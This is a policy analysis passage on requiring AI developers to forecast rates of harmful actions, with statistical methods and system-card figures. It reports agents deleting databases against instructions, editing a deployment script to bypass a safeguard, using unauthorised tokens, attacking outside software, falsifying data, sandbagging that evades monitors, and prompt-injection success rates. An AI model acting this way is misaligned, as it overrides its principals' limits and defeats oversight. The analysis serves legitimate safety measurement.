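# Should AI developers be required to state estimated rates of harmful actions before deployment?

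## The proposed requirement and the argument for it

AI developers test their models before release, and many publish some of the results, but they seldom say how often a model will do something harmful once people are using it. The proposed requirement would make them state an estimate of that rate before deployment, along with its uncertainty. To use invented figures, a developer might write, "We expect about 10 unauthorized deletions per 100,000 coding tasks, probably between 5 and 20."

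In July 2025, a coding agent (an AI system that does programming work by itself, running commands and editing files) from Replit deleted a startup's production database during a code freeze and against repeated instructions. The deleted data included records for over a thousand companies, according to *Toward a public science of model behavior*. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often such deletions happen, and a business deciding whether to give an agent access to its database would like to know whether the rate is once in a thousand tasks or once in ten million. With the invented forecast, a firm that runs 50,000 coding tasks a year could expect about five unauthorized deletions, and would know that the actual number could plausibly be three or ten.

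Such figures are scarce. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for most risks. US law does not fill this gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that it has no broad requirement that developers disclose dangerous model behavior before concrete harm results.

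### Basic terms

A *developer* is the company that trains and releases an AI model. A *deployer* uses the model in its own product or operations. A bank that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model is a deployer, and a developer that runs its own chatbot is both.

A *harmful action* is an output, or a use of a tool, that meets a written definition of harm, whether or not damage follows. An agent that deletes a database without permission has taken a harmful action even if the owner restores everything from a backup. A rate of harmful actions is narrower than a measure of risk. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and a rate covers only the probability.

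A *grader*, usually a person or another AI model with instructions for judging, decides which recorded outputs meet the definition. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also counts simple programs as graders and lists the weaknesses of each type: programs can misjudge outputs that take an unexpected form, models can give different verdicts on the same output and need calibration against human judgments, and people are slow and expensive.

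*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. It is good at finding failures, though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that red teams sometimes miss them. Developers usually describe their red-teaming in a *system card*, the report on testing and safeguards that they publish with a model. A *safety case* is a more ambitious document that gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

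The *point estimate* is the single best figure, which is 10 per 100,000 in the invented statement. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%. A developer that ran 100,000 coding tasks and counted 10 deletions would get a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 18 per 100,000. That interval accounts only for random variation in sampling. If the test tasks differ from what customers ask for, the true rate can lie well outside it, so an honest forecast may need a wider range than the test results alone suggest.

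### Three different duties

Proposals to make developers publish safety figures come in at least three versions, and people can easily defend one with evidence for another.

The most modest version of the requirement is a duty to report test failure rates, meaning the share of test cases in which a model failed. System cards already contain many such figures. But the share depends on how the testers chose the cases. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 tasks, each designed to induce a coding agent to delete something it should leave alone, and the agent does so in 30 of them. The test failure rate is 3%. If one in 300 real tasks presents a similar situation, the rate in ordinary use will be about 10 per 100,000. If the testers had written tasks more likely to induce a deletion, the test failure rate would have been higher for the same model.

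*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does this kind of conversion for copyright violations. The starting point is a failure rate of 0.6% on a public benchmark, which the paper rounds to one in a hundred. It then multiplies by the share of real queries that are adversarial in the relevant way, also about one in a hundred. Those two factors alone give one failure in 10,000 queries. To get from there to a yearly cost, the paper needs three more:

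- the chance that an infringement leads to legal action, about one in a thousand
- the number of queries a year, about three million
- the cost of a case, about $30,000

The product is roughly $10,000 a year, which the paper offers as an order-of-magnitude illustration. The example shows how much a reader must know beyond the benchmark score to apply it to real use.

A duty to forecast would make the developer do that work. Before release, it would have to state the rate of harmful actions it expects in deployment, per stated unit of real use, and the uncertainty in that estimate. The invented statement about deletions is a forecast of this kind. Unlike a test score, a forecast can be proved wrong by later events. A rate of 10 deletions per 100,000 coding tasks implies about 200 over two million tasks, so a count of 1,500 would show that the developer had badly misjudged its model. Williams,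 Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made such forecasts at OpenAI and compared them with the rates they measured after release.

Another version of the requirement would make developers show that the rate is below a limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes doing this in two stages. First, a public authority sets the maximum acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer must then use statistical testing to show, at a stated confidence level, that the true failure rate is below that maximum. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. According to the paper, no major framework for regulating AI sets a numerical level of acceptable risk.

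*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows how a developer might argue that it meets a limit, using a worked safety case for a company it calls RobotCorp. One claim in the safety case is that harms arising without human malice have a probability below 1 in 20,000. Half of this allowance, 1 in 40,000, is for harms through mistakes, and the other half is for harms through scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims that its operators do not share.

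The invented forecast has a point estimate of 10 and a range of 5 to 20. Under a limit of 15, the developer could not release its model, because the range extends above the limit even though the best guess is below it. Under a duty to forecast, the developer could release the model, and so could a rival that stated a forecast of 500. A duty to forecast leaves the question of how much harm is tolerable to deployers, customers and whatever other laws apply. This appeals to people who doubt that a regulator could pick the right limit, but not to those who think somebody must set one.

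This report is mainly about requiring developers to forecast how often their AI systems will take harmful actions. Failure rates in tests are also relevant because forecasts can be based on them, as are limits on the rate of harmful actions, which are an alternative policy.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for requiring forecasts, as reconstructed here, has four premises. It combines the work of writers who each defend part of it, some of whom do not draw its conclusion.

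1. People can define and count harmful actions in such a way that the resulting figure means something.
2. Developers can estimate the rate before release, with known accuracy.
3. Publishing the estimate leads to better decisions.
4. Compulsion does better than voluntary publication and better than the alternatives.

The conclusion needs all four premises, but they don't have to hold for every kind of harm at once. They might hold for deleting files and fail for helping to build a weapon, in which case a sensible law would require forecasts of deletions and deal with weapons some other way. Feasibility comes first, because developers who cannot produce a figure will guess if the law requires one. *AI Regulation*, an essay for a George Washington Law Review symposium, raises this as a problem for disclosure rules in general, which may require information that nobody can collect.

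Someone could also accept most of the argument and still oppose a law. Chan, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, comes close to this position in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. Chan wants developers to report how far their models adhere to their "model specs", the documents in which developers describe intended behavior, but leaves open whether and when the law should require such reports. Someone who doubts the value of publication might still want developers to send their forecasts to a regulator in confidence.

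#### Counting

An agent's log can record every command it ran, but a grader has to decide which deletions were "unauthorized", the word used in the invented statement. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a project folder has permitted some deletions but not necessarily all of them. Other behaviors are even harder to count. Chan observes that a rule never to produce a certain kind of content is simpler to assess than a rule that balances two principles, and that a person whom a model has manipulated may not notice. The premise requires only definitions good enough that a rise from 10 to 40 reflects a change in what the model does rather than a change in who is grading. The main objection, from Chan, is that a figure such as 95% adherence, or the gap between 95% and 98%, may mean little, and that two developers' results may not be comparable even for behaviors with the same name.

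#### Estimating

A forecast has "known accuracy" when the deployer knows how large its error usually is. A deployer can plan around a forecast if it knows that the forecast is usually right to within a factor of two. The same forecast is much less useful if the deployer has to wonder whether the true rate might be fifty times higher. Developers can draw on records of how people used their earlier models, and each new release lets them compare a forecast with the outcome. After ten such comparisons, a developer can attach a track record to its eleventh forecast. However, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The rarest failures, which may be the most serious, can therefore stay hidden until after release.

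#### Deciding

Both customers and developers could act on a published rate. Take again the firm that expects five deletions a year, and suppose that each one costs it $20,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a backup system that prevents the loss for $30,000 is worth buying. At a hundredth of that rate, the expected loss is $1,000 and the system would cost more than it saves. Without a figure, the firm has to rely on reputation and anecdote. Customers could also compare models before choosing one. The developer might delay the release and fix the model if a manager had to sign a statement forecasting 500 deletions per 100,000 tasks.

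*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report prepared for the state, makes the general case that requiring companies to publish information can align their incentives with consumer protection and give recognition to good safety practice. Chan hopes that evidence of adherence could start a "race to the top" among developers. But Chan also warns that developers who must show good numbers may, instead of improving their models, describe behaviors vaguely or leave out the ones on which they expect to do badly.

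#### Compelling

If publication is voluntary, the developer with the worst rate has the most reason not to publish. A developer that alone reports 10 deletions per 100,000 tasks may even lose customers to a competitor that has 50 and publishes nothing. Developers that do publish can choose the categories and units that make them look best. A law could hold all developers to the same definitions and deadline. Chan makes the related point that a developer might adopt a costly safety process only if it knows that others are trying to do the same.

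The premise also claims that a compulsory forecast would do better than both voluntary publication and the other measures a legislature could enact with the same effort. These include confidential review by independent auditors, liability for damage, mandatory incident reports, and a limit of the sort that Levy and Perl propose. Opposition on this point comes from both sides. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that companies' own safeguards are already outpacing the rules. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI regulation, says of a California disclosure law that "mere transparency is insufficient".

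## What counts as a harmful action, and per what

The argument's first premise is that people can define and count harmful actions well enough to produce a meaningful figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good test of this premise because OpenAI and its outside testers measured one model's misbehavior in many ways and got very different rates. The table compares some of them with the results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

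| What the testers counted | Per what | Conditions | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | Simulated coding task | Past requests from OpenAI staff | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Flags at severity 1 or 2 | Simulated coding task | Past requests from OpenAI staff | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Misaligned outcomes | Adversarial workplace task | Agent has a policy on when to ask permission | 3.0% | 8.0% |
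| Misaligned outcomes | Adversarial workplace task | No such policy | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | Work task that starts at a barrier | Maximum reasoning effort, no outside safeguards | 19% | 64% |
| False data labels | Simulated research task | No explanation of the harm that false labels do | 0.17% | 36% |
| Attacks on outside targets | Simulated hacking test | Instructions silent on internet access | 12% | Not given |
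| Attacks on outside targets | Simulated hacking test | Instructions rule out internet access | 0.4% | Not given |

"Misaligned" here means contrary to what the user or the developer intended. Astra's figures range from 0.063% to 19%, a factor of 300, and they can all be correct because the testers were measuring different things. Astra looks about twice as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol on the coding tasks and 200 times as safe on the data labels. To interpret any of these figures, a reader has to know what event the testers counted, how severe it was, what unit the rate is per, what the test conditions were, and who or what did the grading.

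### Events and severity

For the coding figures, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last step of each. An AI monitor then graded the results on a scale from 0 to 4. Low-severity flags are for behavior such as overstating confidence or claiming success too early. Level 3 is for behavior that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model received a flag at that level.

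The published rate depends heavily on where the monitor draws the line between levels 2 and 3. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, but about 7,400 of its tasks drew a flag at level 1 or 2. If the monitor had rated 1% of those tasks at level 3 instead, the count would have risen to about 108. A developer could lower its published rate by raising the threshold for level 3, without changing the model.

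Even with a full record of what happened, people can disagree about whether an action was unauthorized. In one of the four cases that OpenAI describes, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret token in its settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service, though nobody had told it that it could. Many security teams would object strongly, but an engineer trying to fix the problem might be grateful. In another case, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard blocked such deployments, so Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception. The user had asked for roughly that outcome. Astra's edit counts as harmful only if a user's request cannot override the company's safeguard, so the definition has to specify whose permission counts.

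These cases support Chan's worry that two developers' figures may not be comparable even for behaviors with the same name. One company's monitor might flag both incidents and another's might flag neither. A shared definition with worked examples would reduce such differences. Requiring every developer's grader to score the same recorded cases would also help, because readers could then see how strict each grader is.

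### The unit

OpenAI's monitor graded only the last turn of each coding task, the part that Astra had redone, so the 0.063% is a rate per final turn rather than per task. A whole task with several turns offers more chances for a harmful action.

The choice of unit also affects how a trend looks. OpenAI tested Astra as the model for "dots", agents that run continuously and handle one task after another, by giving it sequences of related tasks in the same workspace. What the user had authorized often changed between tasks without the user saying so. In sequences of seven tasks, 8.6% of runs were flagged for going moderately beyond what the user had authorized, compared with 19.7% in sequences of twelve. The rate per sequence more than doubled, but dividing by the number of tasks gives about 1.2% and 1.6%, a much smaller rise. The doubling therefore comes mostly from the longer sequences, with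 some sign that the model also gets worse at tracking permissions as the number of tasks grows.

As agents take on longer assignments, rates per task will tend to rise even if behavior each hour stays the same, because an agent that works for a week has many opportunities to delete the wrong thing. For such agents, a rate per hour of work or per thousand commands would be easier to compare across models. A deployer that knows how long its assignments last could convert that rate into a rate per assignment.

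### The conditions

In the workplace tests, OpenAI set Astra to work in email, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions that made mistakes likely. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. The policy reduced Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%, but reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's from 18.8% to 8.0%. It also reversed the ranking of two older models, as Sol did slightly better than the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna without the policy (18.8% against 19.7%) but slightly worse with it (8.0% against 7.2%). The policy is on by default, so the rates with the policy are the relevant ones for most customers.

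The wording of the instructions can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra left the exercise and attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly, a thirtyfold drop.

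A few weeks later AISI published fuller results with a higher headline figure. In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) reported that Astra carried out complete supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, clearer instructions cut complete attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, roughly a sixfold drop. So even the benefit of clear instructions varies. Someone who saw only the figures of 12% and 29.2%, both from the same institute in the same month, might think the model had become more dangerous in between.

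A forecast of ordinary use would have to reflect how customers write instructions, and many write vaguely. It would also have to state which safeguards are running. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers switched off the classifiers that block hacking to see what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. The technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), adds that those safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behavior. Results without safeguards help a developer decide how far to trust the model itself, but a customer who will always have the safeguards on needs the rate measured with them on.

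A single forecast for GPT-6 Astra would be wrong for some customers, because safeguards can differ between customers. OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that can pause an agent when it detects serious misalignment, but does not apply it to one of the interfaces that other companies' software can use to call the model. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot automatically stop the agent.

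The rate also depends on how much computation the model uses. When OpenAI gave Astra a task that needed web search and took away the search tool, the model failed to admit the problem in 1.6% of runs at the maximum reasoning setting and in 3.0% of runs with a simulated time budget of four minutes. A developer that tests only at the maximum setting may be reporting a rate for a setting that few people use.

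### Hard tests and ordinary use

OpenAI repeatedly warns that its difficult tests do not measure how often its models fail in production. It built its main safety benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly. Its test of factual errors uses conversations in which users had complained of a factual error. It chose the coding tasks in its deception test because they were likely to elicit dishonesty.

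Hard tests can also exaggerate progress. To measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to defeat its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of those in the high-risk biology category, while Astra refused 97.3%. Some of that gap must exist because the prompts were written to defeat the older models, and the card describes those models' low scores as expected for that reason.

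The simulated coding tasks are the closest to ordinary use because they began as real requests. OpenAI still considers them better evidence about risks inside the company than about risks to customers, whose work differs from that of its engineers. Suppose the same rate applied to a service handling a million coding tasks a day, a figure chosen only for illustration. At 0.063%, the monitor would raise about 630 severity 3 flags a day, or roughly 230,000 a year, as well as some 136,000 milder flags a day. The severity 3 estimate is rough, if only because of sampling error, since it rests on just 34 flags. It also assumes that Astra behaves the same way in a simulation as in real work.

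OpenAI writes that "the prevalence of this behavior is very low". At one flag in about 1,600 tasks, that is a fair description, but so is "hundreds of times a day". OpenAI's shorter public summary, *Safety overview* (2026), gives neither the rate nor the count, and states only that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" as its predecessor. That could mean a drop from 1,350 flags a day to 630, or from two to one. A company deciding how many people to hire to review incidents needs a rate with a stated unit to know which.

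### When the grader is wrong

Everything so far has taken the grader's verdicts at face value. Two numbers describe how reliable a grader is. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful actions that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. They determine what the developer will see:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

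Suppose a model takes 10 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks, and the grader catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless tasks. It will catch 9 of the 10 harmful actions and also flag about 100 of the 99,990 harmless tasks. If the developer counts all 109 flags as harmful actions, the reported rate will be about 11 times the true rate. When harm is this rare, even a grader that is right on 99.9% of harmless tasks will produce many more false flags than correct ones.

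Rearranging the equation gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, that is (0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), which again gives 10 per 100,000. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test.

The correction works well when the observed rate is far above the false-positive rate. When the two are close, the result depends on the small difference between them. If the developer estimates the false-positive rate at 0.08% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate is 32 per 100,000. At 0.12%, it is minus 12 per 100,000, which is impossible. To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points, the developer would need to run the grader on about 96,000 outputs known to be harmless. The formula also fails if the grader flags harmful and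 harmless outputs at nearly the same rate, because the denominator is close to zero.

A change in the grader can look like a change in the model. If the true rate of harmful actions rose from 10 to 40 per 100,000 tasks, the grader above would flag 27 more tasks per 100,000. If its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.13%, it would flag about 30 more, even with no change in the model. Developers can avoid this confusion by running the old and new models on the same tasks with the same grader, as OpenAI did for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that scores in one system card generally shouldn't be compared with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. For example, the coding monitor now tracks 11 categories of misalignment instead of 6. A law that required figures to be comparable from year to year would have to make developers regrade older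 models whenever they change the grader.

An easier way to remove false positives is to have people read the flags. Reading 109 flags takes a few days at most and leaves the 9 real cases. OpenAI did this in two of its tests of Astra with long time budgets. The grader had flagged one attempt to break a restriction in each test, and manual review found that both flags were mistaken. Outside of deliberately constructed cases, every flag OpenAI's monitor has ever raised at severity 4 has also been false. For coding, OpenAI reports the 34 flags the monitor raised and describes four of them. If the monitor's false-positive rate at the severity level of these flags were 0.05%, about 27 of the 34 would be false alarms. The rate can't have been much higher than 0.063% on these tasks, because false alarms alone would then have exceeded 34.

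Misses are harder to deal with. In the invented example, the grader passed nearly 100,000 tasks, too many for people to read, and one harmful action remains among them. Developers therefore estimate sensitivity by planting harmful actions and counting how many the grader catches. To test the system that reviews risky commands from dots, OpenAI edited real records so that an action became unauthorized, making 30 cases in each of six categories. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that planted cases resemble real ones.

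Sensitivity also varies widely with the kind of harm. When OpenAI told Astra to break into a decoy server, a monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on coding tasks and hide it, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught 2.1% of cases. A single sensitivity figure therefore can't correct a count that mixes different kinds of misbehavior. Astra was following instructions in both tests, so they don't measure how often it would do these things unprompted.

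The coding results may also overstate how much safer Astra is than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitor judged misalignment from the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and OpenAI found elsewhere in the card that Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more often leave out incriminating evidence. If the two models had misbehaved equally often, but the monitor had caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases and only 42% of Astra's, it would have raised 73 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra, as OpenAI reported. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because OpenAI expects that monitors could recognize highly destructive actions without any reasoning to read, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on several other tests of respect for restrictions. Still, we can't conclude that misalignment halved until someone measures the monitor's sensitivity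 separately for each model.

### Spontaneous harm and misuse

Harm is *spontaneous* when nobody is trying to make the model misbehave, as in Astra's coding tasks. The rate of spontaneous harm depends on the model, its safeguards and the work people give it. *Misuse* requires a person who wants the harm, and its rate in deployment depends on how many such people there are and how hard they try.

Prompt injection belongs mostly with misuse, although the user is innocent. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, a document or a code repository. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made over 272,000 attempts at this kind of attack against 13 leading models in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, and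 that every model failed to resist at least some of them.

OpenAI tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts at a scenario 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's automated tests, attacks on Astra succeeded on only 0.21% of queries. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would succeed about 3% of the time, so repeated attempts explain only part of the difference between the two results. The attacks and scenarios also differed. OpenAI's attacker sent 16,600 malicious emails in tests of dots, which have a stricter policy on when to ask for confirmation, and none succeeded.

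Models from other companies show the same dependence on effort and setting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported from a system card that a single injection attempt against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 attempts. But about a fifth of the attacks still failed after 200, which suggests that the model is vulnerable to some attacks and resistant to others. Developers therefore can't calculate a determined attacker's success rate from a casual attacker's, and have to test both.

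The attacker's skill matters just as much. OpenAI tested the older model GPT-5.1 in the same arena against human red-teamers and GPT-Red, an AI system it trained to find attacks. The people found a successful attack in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Publishing either figure as GPT-5.1's overall vulnerability would be misleading.

To turn such a figure into a deployment rate, the developer has to multiply it by the share of real tasks in which an attack takes place, as in the copyright example. Suppose attackers target one agent task in 10,000, make 15 attempts at each, and succeed in 8.5% of the tasks they target. That gives 0.85 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks. If a criminal group then automates the attack and it reaches one task in 100, the rate rises to 85 per 100,000. The developer's forecast would be too low by a factor of 100, even though the model hadn't changed and the tests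 were accurate.

It would be unfair to judge a developer by that outcome, but the difficulty shouldn't excuse it from giving any estimate. A rule could require developers to state a deployment rate for spontaneous harm and, for misuse, the success rate of a described attacker given a stated number of attempts. After release, the developer or the deployer can measure how often attacks occur and multiply that by the success rate to update the estimated rate of misuse. For this to work, incident records would have to note whether an attacker was involved, which isn't always obvious from the action alone. In the AISI test, Astra wrote malicious code and created fake identities to get it accepted, which looks exactly like misuse, but it had only been asked to complete an exercise.

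### Harms of very unequal size

A rate per task counts every harmful action once, however bad it is. Two coding agents could each make 10 unauthorized deletions per 100,000 tasks. One deletes only temporary files, which costs $50 each time. The other deletes temporary files at the same cost nine times out of ten, but the tenth time it deletes a production database, which costs $2 million. Their published rates would be identical, though the expected damage per 100,000 tasks would be $500 for the first and just over $2 million for the second.

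An overall rate can also fall while the rates of some harms rise. In OpenAI's workplace tests, adding the confirmation policy cut Astra's unauthorized transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruptions from zero to 0.3%. Those two increases are small enough to be due to chance. But a bank and a hospital would care about different kinds of harm, and neither would learn much from the overall fall to 3.0%.

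Weighting each harmful action by the damage it does and publishing the expected loss would be difficult, because the developer rarely knows the damage. The same deletion may be a nuisance to a hobbyist with a backup and a disaster for a clinic without one. Putting a price on leaked medical records or a death is even harder, and people would reasonably dispute any price the developer chose. The expected loss would also depend heavily on the rarest and largest losses, which testing is least likely to reveal.

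It makes more sense for the developer to publish a separate rate for each kind of harm at each level of severity, and for deployers to supply their own costs. A firm that loses $20,000 per deletion can multiply that by the published deletion rate. But dividing the data this way leaves fewer incidents behind each rate. Astra's 34 serious flags would average about three for each of the monitor's 11 categories, too few to draw much of a conclusion about any of them. A regulator would have to choose a handful of important categories and let the developer combine the rest.

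Some harms do not fit a per-task count. OpenAI notes that a user can spread a harmful project over several sessions and accounts so that every step looks permissible, and a grader that examines one task at a time will then find nothing to flag. Agents can also act together. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, while being tested, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and communicated with one another during the break-in. A grader could count that as one harmful action or as one for each participating agent. Neither count would help a deployer much in estimating the chance of another such break-in. OpenAI assesses the risk of hacking by malicious users per operation or campaign, and a forecast of harms like these would need a similar unit.

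## What can be concluded from a limited number of tests

The second premise of the argument is that developers can estimate the rate of harmful actions before release, with known accuracy. The most direct method is to test the model on a random sample of the tasks people will give it, count the harmful actions and divide by the number of tasks. This works well for common failures, but when failures are rare, a developer can run a long test, see none and still be unable to rule out a rate that would matter to its customers.

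### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same probability p of taking a harmful action on every task, and what happens on one task has no effect on the next. The chance of one clean task is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to −p. So np ≈ 3, or

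upper bound ≈ 3/n

If an AI system takes no harmful actions in *n* independent test tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful actions is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 tasks with no harmful actions, the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 tasks cannot show that.

Measuring a rate takes far more tasks than showing that it is below a limit. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, a tester has to see about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 failures, according to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on self-driving cars from the research organization RAND. The table shows roughly how many tasks this takes for three rates.

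| Rate | Clean tasks for a 95% bound | Clean tasks for a 99% bound | Tasks for a 95% bound if one fails | Tasks to measure the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 | 96,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 96 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million | 960 million |

Counting harmful actions in tests is practical for the rates that many deployers care about, such as the hypothetical 10 deletions per 100,000 tasks. A rate of 1 in 10 million is much harder to establish. If each simulated task cost $1 to run and grade, a clean run of the 30 million tasks needed would cost $30 million. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tasks would also raise 30,000 false alarms, and people would have to read them all before the developer could call the run clean.

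The 95% confidence level also assumes that the developer tests only once. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a harmful action. If the developer tests 20 equally flawed versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A law that required upper bounds would therefore have to require the results of every test, including those for discarded versions.

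### Intervals for the Astra counts

In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor raised no flags at severity 4, the level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of such flags, or up to 55 a day on the illustrative service that handles a million coding tasks a day. OpenAI has not observed Astra taking such an action, and the true rate may well be zero, but these tasks alone can't establish that. If the monitor catches only half of severity 4 actions, the upper bound on the rate of the actions themselves doubles to about 1 in 9,000.

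The 34 flags at severity 3 give a 95% interval of 0.043% to 0.088% around the published rate of 0.063%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 73 flags give 0.106% to 0.169%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. If the flags are independent, Astra's rate is between 30% and 70% lower than its predecessor's.

OpenAI would need about 153,000 tasks to measure Astra's rate to within 20%. If a successor's true rate were 20% lower, OpenAI would need about 200,000 tasks, by Kalra and Paddock's method, to have an 80% chance of showing that the successor was better. That assumes OpenAI already knows Astra's rate exactly. If it had to measure both rates, it would need roughly 440,000 tasks for each model.

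Small counts also need the right formula. The textbook interval is the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, which is acceptable for 34 flags. For three flags it runs from −0.4 to 6.4, and for no flags it has zero width, which would wrongly imply that the developer had proved the rate was zero. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and two companies for using this kind of approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't apply to RAND's figure for failure-free driving, which comes from the same exact formula as the rule of three. An exact interval for three flags runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so three flags in one category and eight in another could easily reflect the same underlying rate.

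### When test cases resemble one another

These calculations assume that each test is a separate piece of evidence, which is often not true. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task and found false data labels in 17 runs. That gives an interval of 0.10% to 0.27%. In 20,000 further runs, the prompts explained the harm that false labels would do, and Apollo found no false labels, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. Both results are precise, but they apply to only one scenario. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would provide better evidence of how often Astra falsifies data in research generally, even though the calculated interval would be wider.

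Records of ordinary use have a milder form of the same problem. One engineer may give an agent dozens of tasks in a workspace where a secret token is easy to find, and several of those tasks may draw a flag for the same reason. A sample that happens to include three such engineers will make the model look worse than a sample that includes none. Survey statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

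effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of tasks in each group, and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. If r is 0, every task counts in full, and if r is 1, all the tasks in a group have the same outcome, so the group counts as a single task.

Suppose the 54,218 tasks came from 1,000 engineers, about 54 each, with a correlation of 0.05. The effective sample size would be about 15,000, which would raise the upper bound for severity 4 from 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 5,000 and widen the interval for severity 3 to roughly 0.03% to 0.12%. Those inputs are invented, but they show that even a small correlation matters when groups are large. Readers can't make this adjustment without knowing how many people, projects or scenarios the tasks came from, so a forecast should give those numbers along with the number of tasks.

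Intervals for attack tests also need to account for similarities between prompts. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its jailbreak tests. If many of the prompts use the same trick, the model will tend to resist them all or fail on them all, and an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

### Software that almost never fails

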